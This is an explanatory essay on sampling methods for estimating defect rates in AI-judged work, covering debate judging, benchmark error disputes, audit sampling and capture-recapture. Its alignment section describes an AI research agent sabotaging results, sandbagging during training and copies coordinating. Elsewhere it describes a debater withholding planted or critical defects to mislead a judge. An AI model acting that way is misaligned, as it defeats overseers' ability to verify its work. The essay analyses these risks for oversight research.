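Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Where debate helped, the verdicts of judges who saw only the solution and that statement matched those of judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. The challenger could submit one objection to each function he disputes, and the judge could rule without hearing a reply. This would save a lot of work on a sample of several hundred functions.

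Debate may not make an estimated defect rate more accurate, even where it improves judging. Where debate helped, it mainly led judges to accept fewer wrong solutions, which would be misses in the codebase dispute. They rejected right solutions about as often as before. Suppose debate cut the codebase judge's misses from 20% to 12% and left false alarms at 3%. With a true defect rate of 2%, the observed rate would rise slightly, from 4.5% to 4.7%. Halving the false alarms instead would lower it to 3.1%. The judge with fewer misses is still more useful, because the observed rates expected under the two claims are a little further apart, but the observed rate remains well above the true one.

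The experiments also contain very few cases like the codebase. Debaters working alone succeeded about 60% to 74% of the time, so wrong solutions were common. In a codebase with a 2% defect rate, the challenger meets 49 sound functions for every defective one and has a motive to object to all of them. The experiments did not measure how often weak judges would accept those objections.

Some of its results bear on false alarms. Opus 4.5 tended to reject solutions to puzzles it could not solve itself. After seeing the critic's opening, it accepted correct solutions 33 percentage points more often, but also wrong ones about 8 points more often. Elasky and colleagues found that when the judge in the first pairing rejected a solution both debaters had supported, it had often invented a counterexample and made arithmetic mistakes while tracing it through the code.

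When the sampled items are functions, a judge could avoid most false alarms by counting a defect only after running the function and seeing it fail. The rest would come mainly from disputes about which inputs are permitted and what output is correct.

### Disputed error rates in AI benchmarks

Researchers have recently had several disagreements much like the one about the codebase, over how many problems in AI benchmarks are defective. A benchmark is a set of problems for measuring what AI systems can do, with an answer key or automatic tests to mark the results.

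Reviews of BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, show how much disagreement can remain even when every item is checked. Elasky and colleagues had AI reviewers go through every task, and the first pass flagged 646 (57%). A second review of the 494 that had passed found problems in another 126. The team revised 768 tasks and excluded four, together 68% of the benchmark. They also checked their results against ten bugs that users had reported publicly, and the review had independently caught nine.

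Both figures depend heavily on the definition of a defect. The most common complaint, with 552 cases, was that a task's instructions allowed more than one reasonable reading. Under one task's instructions, a date range includes both its first and last day, so 1 to 10 January is ten days, but the test requires nine. Someone who counts only crashing or impossible tests would report a much lower rate. The increase from 57% to 68% was also a matter of judgement. Many of the added tasks had tests so weak that trivial programs could pass them, and the first reviewers had not been confident enough to flag them.

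Defects like these can also make a judge seem less accurate than it is. In an earlier experiment on the unrevised tasks, judges endorsed 90% of failing solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced the increase to faulty instructions and tests. In several of their examples, the debaters' code followed the instructions, the judge accepted it and the test wrongly failed it. Calibrating the judge with those tests would have greatly overestimated its miss rate.

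The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert questions, is between the organisers and outside reviewers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports a 2025 estimate by FutureHouse, which builds AI for science. FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and concluded that published research showed about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers to be wrong or misleading. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

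The benchmark's own team reported lower figures. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) put expert disagreement at 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. How the team combined its reviewers' opinions therefore accounts for about seven of the 11 points between 18% and 29%, and that part of the dispute is about judging items. The rest could come from the definition of a defect, because an answer can be misleading without being wrong, or from the selection of questions, because the team's group included health questions. FutureHouse later released a smaller, vetted set, and Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) systematically checked and revised the benchmark in *HLE-Verified*.

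Qualified reviewers can disagree about the same item. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions from four benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, on which a model's answer had been marked wrong. They decided whether the benchmark, the grader or the model was at fault. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56 (29%), which a third review then settled.

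If there had been only two possible labels, and the students had made mistakes independently and equally often, that much disagreement would mean each was wrong about 17% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because they all read the same AI-written preliminary review and may have made the same mistakes. An error rate of 17% would hide the difference between disputed defect rates of 2% and 6%, though it matters less when a quarter of the items may be defective.

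The students looked only at rejected answers, so their findings can't be projected onto whole benchmarks. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, has the same limitation. OpenAI audited 138 problems that AI models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full 500. Applying the 59.4% to the whole set would be a mistake, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, and tests that reject correct solutions are one cause of those failures.

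The audit gives no defect rate for the other 362 problems, so a critic who says most of the benchmark is broken and a defender who says a sixth of it is could both accept all of OpenAI's findings. They would disagree about whether the audited problems represent the rest, and a fairly small random sample could narrow that dispute. If reviewers drew 60 of the remaining problems at random and correctly found no flawed tests, they could rule out a defect rate of 5% or more among the 362.

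## Weighting items and finding rare critical defects

A critical defect, such as one that lets anyone log in as an administrator, makes the codebase unacceptable on its own, even if the defect rate is low. Suppose exactly one of the 10,000 functions has such a defect. A random sample of n functions includes that function with probability n/10,000, so the judge has to examine 9,500 functions for a 95% chance of drawing it. A random sample of 59 functions, which can rule out a 5% defect rate, would include it only 0.6% of the time.

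A sample is more likely to include a critical defect when there are several. With five, the judge needs about 4,500 draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one. In both cases, the proponent's claim that at most 2% of functions are defective can be true. The judge could correctly rule for her, and the buyer would still be wrong to install the software.

Auditors have a similar problem, since one large false entry can matter more than hundreds of small ones. So they give important items more attention, which is easier when checking money than when checking code.

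### Examining some items in full and grouping the rest

The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify any sampling risk, such as one that could by itself be wrong by as much as the tolerable misstatement. Auditors take these items out of the population and sample only from the rest. They also ordinarily set a lower tolerable misstatement for the sampled part than for the whole account, to leave room for errors elsewhere.

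In the codebase, the judge might examine all 150 functions that handle logins, payments and data deletion, which would take 25 hours at ten minutes each. If the buyer would accept 500 ordinary defects overall, the judge could allow 450 among the other 9,850 functions, a tolerable rate of about 4.6%.

Weighting items works well in accounting because the records usually show which items could do the most damage. A company that records an invoice at $500 can't have overstated it by more than $500. A software function has no such figure. A harmless-looking routine that formats dates might write passwords to a public log. The buyer can partly limit the possible damage, for example by running the date module without access to files or the network. The judge then has better grounds for leaving that module to random sampling.

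Auditors also stratify, dividing the population into groups of similar items and sampling each group separately. The PCAOB notes that this can reduce the sample size. Suppose an old module has 1,000 functions, 150 of them defective, and 50 of the other 9,000 functions are defective, for an overall rate of 2%. A simple random sample of 240 functions would estimate that rate to within about 1.8 percentage points. If the judge instead takes 84 functions from the old module and 156 from the rest, the margin falls to about 1.3 points. A simple random sample would need nearly 450 functions to match that.

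The judge has to weight each group's defect rate by its share of all the functions. Suppose 13 of the 84 functions sampled from the old module are defective, and one of the 156 sampled from elsewhere. The estimate is 0.1 × 13/84 + 0.9 × 1/156, or 2.1%. The raw share is 14 out of 240, or 5.8%, which a challenger could truthfully quote to support his figure of 6%.

Stratification is fairly safe in a dispute because badly chosen groups make the estimate less precise but don't favour either party, as long as the parties fix the groups before the draw. Stratification does little to find a single critical defect unless somebody can say which small group would contain it.

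### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor treats each recorded dollar as a unit, so larger invoices are more likely to be selected. She lists the invoices with a running total, chooses a random starting dollar, and counts forward from it by a fixed interval. She examines every invoice that contains a dollar she lands on.

Suppose a company has recorded $300,000 of invoices. The interval is $10,000 and the random start is $6,200, so the auditor selects 30 dollars. The list begins like this:

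| Invoice | Recorded value | Running total | Selected dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,500 | $2,500 | None |
| B | $5,000 | $7,500 | 6,200th |
| C | $1,500 | $9,000 | None |
| D | $14,000 | $23,000 | 16,200th |
| E | $4,000 | $27,000 | 26,200th |
| F | $800 | $27,800 | None |

Invoice D was certain to be in the sample because it was larger than the interval. Invoice B had a 50% chance and invoice F an 8% chance.

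Suppose the auditor learns that invoice B should have been $4,000. The company overstated it by 20% of its recorded value, which auditors call the tainting. The selected dollar in B represents a whole $10,000 interval, so she projects an overstatement of 20% of $10,000, or $2,000.

She then needs an upper limit. HighBond's *Evaluating errors in a monetary unit sample*, part of a manual for audit software, starts with an allowance called basic precision, which applies even if the sample contains no errors. At 95% confidence it is three intervals, by the same reasoning as the rule of three, so here it is $30,000. Each error adds its tainting multiplied by the interval and by a further allowance for sampling risk. With the standard factor of 1.75 for a single error, invoice B adds 0.20 × $10,000 × 1.75, or $3,500. If she finds no other errors, the upper limit is $33,500, and an auditor who can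 tolerate $35,000 would accept the account.

An error that is smaller in dollars can have a larger effect on the projection. In HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling tutorial*, one customer has no record of an invoice for $6,002.16, and another has an invoice for $13,997.46 that the company entered as $31,997.46. The second error is three times as large, but its tainting is 56%, compared with 100% for the missing invoice, so the missing invoice adds more to the projection if both invoices are smaller than the interval. A $6,000 invoice is less likely to enter the sample than a $32,000 one, so each one that does represents more invoices that the auditor didn't see.

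A judge could do the same with points for importance. If the 10,000 functions share 100,000 points and the judge takes every 400th point, the sample has at most 250 functions and includes every function worth 400 points or more. If none of the sampled functions is defective, the judge can say with 95% confidence that defective functions carry less than about 1.2% of the total importance. This is more useful than a plain defect rate if the points are right.

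### Who sets the weights

Monetary-unit sampling is poor at finding items that a company has recorded at too low a value. In the example above, if the company enters a $90,000 invoice as $900, its chance of selection falls from 100% to 9%. An invoice entered as zero can't be selected. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling* says the method works best when overstatements are more likely than understatements and no items have a value of zero.

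This makes it dangerous to let the proponent assign the importance points. If a login function deserves 800 points and she gives it 2, its chance of selection drops from certainty to 0.5%. Her points also determine what the judge is estimating, so even a judge who examined the whole codebase would count a broken login function as 2 points in 100,000. The challenger shouldn't assign the points either, since he could give too many to functions he already knows are defective.

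One solution is to use separate weights for calculating the total and for selecting functions to audit. The buyer, who will bear the losses, should decide how much each kind of function counts towards the total. For selection, *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes election audits that select batches of ballots in proportion to the largest error each could contain, and compares this to the use of recorded dollar values in financial audits. For code, the judge could ask both parties how much harm each function might do and base the function's chance of selection on the higher estimate. The proponent could then lower a dangerous function's chance of selection only if the challenger also overlooked the danger.

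### Letting a model's predictions guide the draw

A judge may also have an AI model that predicts which functions are defective. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies an auditor in this position, whose AI system scores every transaction. The system was trained on other companies' records, so nobody knows how accurate it will be on the records she is auditing. She therefore can't report its predictions as findings, but she can use them to choose which transactions to check.

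To keep the estimate unbiased, she weights each result by the inverse of its probability of selection. A defect in a function with five times the uniform chance of selection counts as a fifth of a defect, and one in a function with half the uniform chance counts as two. In symbols, let π(i) be item i's share of the total value, f(i) the fraction of it that is wrong, and q(i) the chance of drawing it. Each draw contributes f(i)π(i)/q(i), and the average contribution is

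Σ q(i) × f(i)π(i)/q(i) = Σ π(i)f(i)

The chances cancel under any sampling rule that gives every item some chance of selection, leaving the true misstated fraction. Shekhar and colleagues combine these corrected values with betting tests like the ones described earlier, so the auditor can change the rule after each item and stop once the estimate is precise enough.

An unbiased estimate can still vary too much to be useful. Suppose a model rates a function as almost certainly sound, and the function therefore gets a fiftieth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling. If it is drawn anyway and is defective, it counts as 50 defects, which raises the estimated rate by about 21 percentage points in a sample of 240. The judge can prevent this by making half the draws uniformly and using the model's ratings to weight the other half. Every function then has at least half its uniform chance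 of being drawn, so no defect counts as more than two.

Shekhar and colleagues are similarly cautious about trusting predictions. If the auditor knows that every prediction is within 10% of the truth, she can select transactions in proportion to their value times their predicted error. By an approximate measure of how fast evidence builds up, this is at least 83% as good as the best possible rule. Without such a guarantee, they recommend selecting by recorded value alone and using the predictions only to adjust the estimate. If the sampled transactions have higher predicted errors than average, the method corrects for that, using the results so far to set the size of the correction. In simulations, accurate predictions greatly reduced the number of transactions to audit, and the method learned to ignore inaccurate predictions.

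They also consider an oracle that already knows every error and wants to convince a sceptical observer while revealing as few items as possible. If the oracle chooses the items itself, the observer has no reason to believe anything about the others, so even the oracle has to select items at random. A challenger who lists 600 alleged defects is in much the same position, and a random sample from his list would be more convincing than his own selection.

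The model's predictions help the judge find the single critical defect only if they rank it high. If the model ranks the broken login function among the 100 most suspicious functions, the judge can examine all 100 and find it. If the model ranks it 6,000th, the judge will probably never see it, even though correct weighting will keep the estimated defect rate unbiased.

### Software that must almost never fail

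Engineers met a harder version of this problem when they tried to certify aircraft software. They wanted to bound how often a program fails in use, so they sampled inputs instead of functions. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so seeing one failure would take over a million years of testing on one copy, or 114 years on 10,000 copies. A single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

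They also tested a common shortcut, in which engineers repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The testing time depends on how often the software receives an input. A program that received only one a day could reach the same standard with about 16 months of rapid testing, but flight control software handles ten or more every second.

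Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after also considering redundancy and good engineering practice. They found that even all the evidence combined would often fall short by several orders of magnitude. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they still thought this was true. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more tests, but it remained uncertain whether the program that marks the results is right. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, because what engineers can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can do.

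Their 2011 article also distinguishes evidence that software rarely fails from evidence that it has no faults. Careful development and formal proofs can provide the second kind without billions of hours of testing. A proponent accused of a critical defect could similarly offer a proof, for example that no unauthorised user can log in. But someone still has to check that the proof covers the right property, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody keeps records of how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

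In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that prior testing can't demonstrate the safety that systems like avionics need, but questions whether the software itself has to be so reliable. If a pilot or a backup system can prevent an accident when the software fails, engineers may be able to repair the fault before it hurts anyone. The failure rate is then much more informative, because no single failure is a disaster.

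### Low stakes and high stakes

*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) uses the same consideration to divide the AI alignment problem into low-stakes alignment and handling catastrophes. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only a system's average behaviour over a long period matters. If the system starts to behave badly, its developers can collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

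He also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the delay before the developers can retrain the system on that decision, and T the number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to be at most proportional to

ρk√T

The loss per decision then shrinks as the system keeps working. With 100 times as many decisions, the bound on the total loss is ten times as large, so the bound on the average loss is a tenth as large. But the bound is worthless if ρk is about as large as everything at stake. The guarantee has also been proved only for simple kinds of learning problem, and Christiano relies on informal arguments to extend it to neural networks.

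A codebase is low-stakes in this sense if its defects cause small, visible failures and the buyer can repair them quickly. A 2% defect rate in such a codebase is a good guide to how much trouble to expect. But if one defect could release every customer's records, the loss would happen before the buyer could repair the defect.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply this distinction to debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In theirs, an AI agent does research in an offline data centre, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and then sends back a paper. Its developers then reset the data centre. The safety case is meant to rule out sabotage, such as faked results. Buhl and colleagues argue that training through debate could limit the agent's share of wrong outputs to a small fraction ε, and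 that continued training could keep it there.

A limit on the share of errors doesn't measure how harmful each one is, so Buhl and colleagues assume every error is as harmful as it could be. They argue that successful sabotage would take some minimum number of bad actions, Z, and that an agent with error rate ε is unlikely to make that many errors in one run. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions and ε is 0.1%. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million, so the agent is safe if Z is 10, but if Z is 1, the chance of sabotage is 63%.

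Assuming independence is generous when the system might be planning sabotage. An agent that makes ten errors in one run and none in the next nine also has an average error rate of 0.1%. Buhl and colleagues require that runs can't coordinate, which is one reason for the resets, but they acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating. They also put the final paper through repeated debates and use it only if it passes every one, much as an auditor examines the largest items in full.

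They say that their argument fails in high-stakes settings and, with current techniques, isn't strong even in low-stakes ones. Among other gaps, nobody yet knows how to show that a model isn't deliberately holding back during training. For high-stakes settings, one hope they offer is that the errors human judges miss will tend to be the less serious ones. That would help with a codebase too, but an opponent who wants to cause harm has an incentive to make the missed errors serious.

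### Searching instead of sampling

However, debate doesn't need a random sample to find a critical defect. The challenger can search the whole codebase and show the judge an input that gets past the broken login function, so the judge checks one function instead of 9,500. It seems right to let the challenger present critical defects separately, whatever the defect rate estimated from the sample.

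It is harder to know what to conclude if the challenger presents nothing. Suppose the judge thinks before the debate that there is a 20% chance the codebase contains a critical defect. The table shows how much the challenger's silence should reassure the judge, depending on how likely the challenger would be to find and present such a defect if there were one.

| Chance that the search would reveal a critical defect | Chance that one remains after the search reveals nothing |
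|---|---|
| 2.6% (a random sample of 259 functions) | 19.6% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.25% |

A good search is worth far more than a random sample here, but its value depends almost entirely on what share of the defects it catches. Two 2026 studies discussed earlier found very different catch rates. The AI reviewers of BigCodeBench caught nine of ten reported bugs, while the AI judge in *Catching One in Five* caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns. Even the higher rate is uncertain, because with only ten bugs the true rate could plausibly be as low as 61%.

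Finding a critical defect in a large codebase is probably harder than reviewing BigCodeBench's short, self-contained tasks. But a challenger in a debate has a stronger motive to keep looking than either of these reviewers had, and needs to find only one defect. A judge who assumed a 90% catch rate for an unfamiliar codebase would be guessing.

### Estimating what the search missed

A third party can measure the challenger's catch rate by planting defects. Before the search, the third party inserts 20 defects into a copy of the codebase and commits to a secret list of them. If the challenger reports 16 of the 20, his catch rate is about 80%. If he also reports 40 real defects, there are probably about 50 in total, of which he has missed about ten. Afterwards the third party reveals the list and the proponent goes back to the clean copy.

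The same test can estimate how well he finds critical defects, even if the codebase has none of its own. If he reports all 20 planted critical defects, the judge can be 95% confident that his catch rate for defects of that kind is at least 86%. But the planted defects have to be as hard to find as real ones. A missing password check is easy to plant, but it is also much easier to notice than an obscure flaw that may have survived years of review.

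Planting also fails if the challenger can tell which defects are planted. Suppose he finds all 20 planted defects and 40 real ones. If he reports everything, the judge estimates 40 real defects. If he withholds ten of the planted ones, his catch rate appears to be 50% and the estimate doubles to 80, which helps him in a dispute about the rate. If he is colluding with the proponent, or wants to exploit a critical defect later, he can report all the planted defects and withhold the critical one. The judge will then conclude that his search was thorough and that there was nothing critical to find.

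Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, avoids planting anything. Two reviewers search the codebase separately. Suppose one lists 40 defects, the other lists 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 20 of the second's 50, or 40%. If that is also the share of all defects that the first reviewer found, the 40 on the first list are 40% of the total, so there are about 100. In general, the estimate is

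n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of defects on both. The two reviewers have found 70 different defects between them, so about 30 remain. With lists this short, the total could reasonably be anywhere from 76 to 124.

That range covers only random error, and it assumes that a defect found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other defect to be found by the second. In practice, both reviewers will tend to find the easy ones. If the codebase also had 100 defects too obscure for either reviewer, the reviewers' lists would not change and the estimate would still be 100, half the true figure. Two copies of one AI model could easily produce this result. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to safety designs that rely on separately written programs failing independently. They thought experiments could not justify that assumption at the reliability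 aircraft need.

Withholding distorts this estimate even more easily, because no reviewer has to say anything false:

| What the first reviewer reports | First list | Second list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything found | 40 | 50 | 20 | 100 |
| Leaves out ten defects that the other reviewer also found | 30 | 50 | 10 | 150 |
| Leaves out the 20 that the other reviewer missed | 20 | 50 | 20 | 50 |

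The reviewer can do this without seeing the other list, which probably includes the obvious defects but not the obscure ones. A reviewer who favours the challenger can leave out some obvious defects, and one who favours the proponent can leave out the obscure ones. If reviewers were paid for each confirmed defect they reported before learning what anyone else had found, they would lose money by withholding defects, but this wouldn't stop a reviewer who stands to gain more from the dispute than from the payments.

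Capture-recapture also gives no estimate when neither reviewer finds a critical defect, because both lists of critical defects are empty and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The buyer still has what the planted defects showed about the reviewers, and can limit the damage an undiscovered defect could do, for example by restricting permissions or giving the software to a few users first.

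## Defects that no single item contains

A judge who examines a broken login function can see what is wrong with it, though it may be hard to find. Other defects don't belong to any one item. Two scenes in a novel can each be fine and still contradict each other, and a plan made of reliable steps can be unreliable as a whole. Even when every defect is within a single item, the defect rate depends on how someone divided the work into items.

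### One program, several defect rates

Suppose a program has 100 functions and ten of them are defective, a rate of 10%. A programmer then splits each of the 90 sound functions into three. The program does what it did before, but it now has 280 functions, so the defect rate falls to 3.6%.

| How someone divides the program | Defective units | All units | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original functions | 10 | 100 | 10% |
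| Each sound function split into three | 10 | 280 | 3.6% |
| Every function split into three, with each fault in one part | 10 | 300 | 3.3% |
| Ten files of ten functions, with one defective function in each | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Ten files of ten functions, with all the defective ones in one file | 1 | 10 | 10% |

The proponent usually gains from small units and the challenger from large ones.

The same thing happens with text. FActScore measures a text's accuracy by splitting it into short claims and calculating the share that a reference source supports. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) split the same set of biographies by several methods and got different scores. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, notes that very small claims can lose the context a checker needs, so neither the finest nor the coarsest split is ideal.

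Weighting functions by length removes some of this freedom. If all 100 original functions have 30 lines, the defective ones contain 10% of the lines, and splitting the sound ones doesn't change that. But splitting the defective functions still lowers the figure, to 3.3% if each fault ends up in a ten-line part.

The buyer should therefore choose the rule for dividing the work into items before the parties mark any of them and, if possible, before anyone writes the work. Otherwise an AI system that expects a judge to count functions could write its simplest code as many tiny functions. The buyer should set the tolerable rate only after seeing how many items the rule produces, because 5% means five defects among 100 functions and 14 among 280.

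Such a rule is easiest to write for code, because a standard tool will give both parties the same list of functions. Scenes have no clear markers, so two readers may disagree about whether a conversation that moves from the kitchen to the garden is one scene or two. A judge could use blocks of 1,000 words instead, which leave little to argue about but cut some scenes in half. Plan steps are the easiest to manipulate, because "move the freezer" can be written as one step or a dozen.

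### Faults between functions

*VULPO* (2025) gives an example from an operating system. One function calls a second to build a piece of text and uses the result without checking that it exists. The second relies on a third, which can return nothing when the computer runs out of memory. A small AI model given only the first function consistently classified it as safe. It identified the defect when it was also given the code of the other two.

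Security flaws usually seem to be impossible to identify from one function alone. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examined 151 vulnerable functions from three datasets, and in every case identifying the flaw required information from outside the function. In 40% to 47% of cases, depending on the dataset, that information concerned the inputs that other code passes to the function. Ordinary bugs may be easier to see in isolation, but the rest of the program often determines which inputs a function has to handle.

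The judge can still draw functions one at a time, as long as the parties may show other code when arguing about each one. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) similarly reports potential vulnerabilities in single functions, and whether each one is real depends on the surrounding code. In a debate, the challenger would have to show that some other part of the program creates the conditions that make the vulnerability real.

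The parties also need a rule for counting a fault that involves several units. If one function returns a distance in miles and another treats it as kilometres, a judge could count two defective functions, one or none. The choice of rule matters more for larger faults. *An Analysis of Bug Distribution in Object Oriented Systems* (2009) found that most bugs in two large programming tools affected one or a few source files, but some affected tens or hundreds. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) considered leaving out bugs that span several files, treating each as a single bug, or counting every affected file. Counting files gave 18% more cases than counting bugs.

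One workable rule is to assign each fault involving two functions to the one that breaks their documented agreement. Alternatively, the judge could sample the places where one function calls another. A codebase of 10,000 functions has nearly 50 million pairs, but most pairs never interact, and a tool can list most of the calls.

### Contradictions in a novel

A novel has no equivalent of a list of calls, because any scene can contradict any other. A novel of 300 scenes has 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs. If ten of those pairs contain a contradiction and every scene is fine on its own, a judge who reads scenes separately will find no defects. The ten contradictions are 0.02% of the pairs. If they involve 20 different scenes, the defect rate is 6.7% of scenes when the judge counts both scenes in each pair, or 3.3% when the judge counts only the later one.

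The judge has several ways to get a 95% chance of finding at least one:

| Method | Scenes drawn or read | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Draw pairs at random | Practically all 300 | About 11,600 |
| Draw scenes at random and compare them all with each other | About 153 | About 11,600 |
| Draw scenes at random and compare each with everything before it | 77, plus the earlier text | About 11,500 |

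The number of comparisons is almost the same, but reading half the scenes is much less work than reading them all. That saving depends on the contradictions being spread across many scenes. If one scene contradicts ten others, the judge can find a contradiction only if the sample includes that scene, and a 95% chance of including it requires about 285 random scenes.

The last method suits a debate best because the challenger can compare the scenes with earlier passages. For each of the 77 scenes drawn, he names the earlier passage it contradicts, if there is one, and the judge reads the two together. At ten minutes per pair, the judge needs at most 13 hours. The method fails if the challenger can't find the contradictions.

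Comparing pairs will also miss some inconsistencies. One scene says that Anna was born in 1950, another that her brother is three years younger, and a third that he turned 30 in 1990. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three, and the novel has about 4.5 million sets of three scenes.

### How well readers find plot holes

In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) created plot holes by altering published short stories. They took a fact from the first act, had an AI model rewrite the story as if the fact were false, and joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. People then checked that each combined story contained a real contradiction. The test had 207 of these stories and 207 unaltered ones, averaging 731 words.

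The best AI model correctly classified 76% of the stories as flawed or sound. A group of nine English students, who judged a sample of 50, got the same score. On longer stories, averaging about 2,700 words, the best model got 61%, where guessing would get about 50%. These are older models, and later results are much better.

Ahuja and colleagues also tried a program that compared every pair of sentences without the rest of the story. It classified 53% of the short stories correctly and scored 0.04 out of 1 when it also had to locate the contradiction. Sentences that seem to conflict often make sense in context, for example when a character is bluffing. A judge who reads two scenes side by side could make the same mistake, so the proponent needs to be able to cite a passage that explains the apparent conflict.

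In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had AI models write stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and another model check them for contradictions. The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length. The conflicting passages in geographical contradictions were on average 31% of the story's length apart, so checking only neighbouring scenes would miss many of these errors.

The checker's developers tested it by planting 1,000 errors in 200 stories. It found 55% of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional writers found only 17% of the errors according to the paper's text, or 14% according to its results table. The writers earned $1 a story and finished all 200 within two days, so their low score may reflect haste more than ability.

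A judge who reads a whole novel at once may also report too few contradictions. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) gave an AI judge complete stories written by an early version of their system. It reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in stories of 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000, so the rate per 10,000 words fell by about half. They attribute this to the judge's inability to list every contradiction in such a long text. A longer story can also dilute a few errors if the rest of it is coherent (*ConWriter*, 2026).

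Wan and Chen had the judge look for contradictions only in roughly the last 10,000 words, using everything before them as evidence. They then planted 120 explicit contradictions, some with the two conflicting statements about 100,000 words apart. The judge reported 119 of them under the right category. A weaker judge had found 93% in the shorter stories but only 53% in the longer ones. Because the planted statements were conspicuous, the results don't show how well either judge would find subtle contradictions.

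The stronger judge also raised many false alarms. Of 24 planted pairs that were consistent, it reported six (25%) as contradictions of the type under test. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 47%. The problem is still serious for a debate, because a challenger would choose pairs that look suspicious. If the judge draws 77 scenes and the challenger objects to all of them, a 25% false alarm rate would produce about 19 false contradictions alongside two or three real ones.

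A story can be flawed without contradicting itself. If a mysterious letter arrives in chapter two and nobody mentions it again, no later scene is wrong, but the story leaves a question unanswered. A judge could test for this by listing the questions the story raises, drawing some at random, and asking the proponent to show where the story resolves them. As with missing functions, the judge has to sample from a list other than the list of existing parts, which here are the scenes.

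### Fifty reliable steps

A plan usually fails if any essential step fails. If a plan has 50 such steps, each of which works 98% of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that all 50 work is 0.98^50, or about 36%. For a 95% chance of success, each step would have to work 99.9% of the time.

A 2% defect rate could also mean that one of the 50 steps is certain to fail, which makes the plan certain to fail too. A judge would have to examine nearly every step to be confident of finding the defect, so it makes more sense to examine them all.

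Even when each of the plan's 50 steps has the same 2% chance of failure, its chance of success depends on how the failures are related. If a single cause, such as a truck breaking down, makes all the steps fail together 2% of the time, the plan works 98% of the time. If no two steps ever fail together, exactly one step fails on every attempt and the plan never works. If the steps fail independently, the plan works 36% of the time, and giving every step an equally reliable, independent backup raises that to 98%. Debate theorists measure this kind of fragility with fractional block sensitivity.

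A planner can make the failure rate per step look better by splitting the steps. If each of the 50 steps becomes ten smaller ones with the same combined reliability, the rate falls from 2% to about 0.2%, but the plan still succeeds only 36% of the time.

Two steps can also conflict even if either would work alone, for example when both need the same truck at nine o'clock. Fifty steps have 1,225 pairs, which a judge could check in about 20 hours at one minute per pair. AI help may be less reliable for long plans. The closest evidence comes from *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025), in which older models found fewer inconsistencies as documents grew longer, especially beyond 5,000 characters. Part of the decline came from information lost in converting the documents to another format.

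### Bugs that share a file

Defects often concentrate in a small part of a codebase. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) found that, after three decades of heavy use, all known defects in the NAG Fortran library, a collection of mathematical routines, were in 20% of its components. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (Callaghan, van der Spuy and Fischer, 2025) studied 16 Java and Python projects and found known faults in only 16% to 17% of modules on average.

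Figures like these can exaggerate the clustering. If 18 faults were spread at random among 100 modules, only about 17 modules would have any. Callaghan and colleagues found that most faulty modules had just one known fault, and that only four of the 16 projects had a module with far more faults than the rest. Their data also undercount the faults, so some apparently clean modules probably have undiscovered ones.

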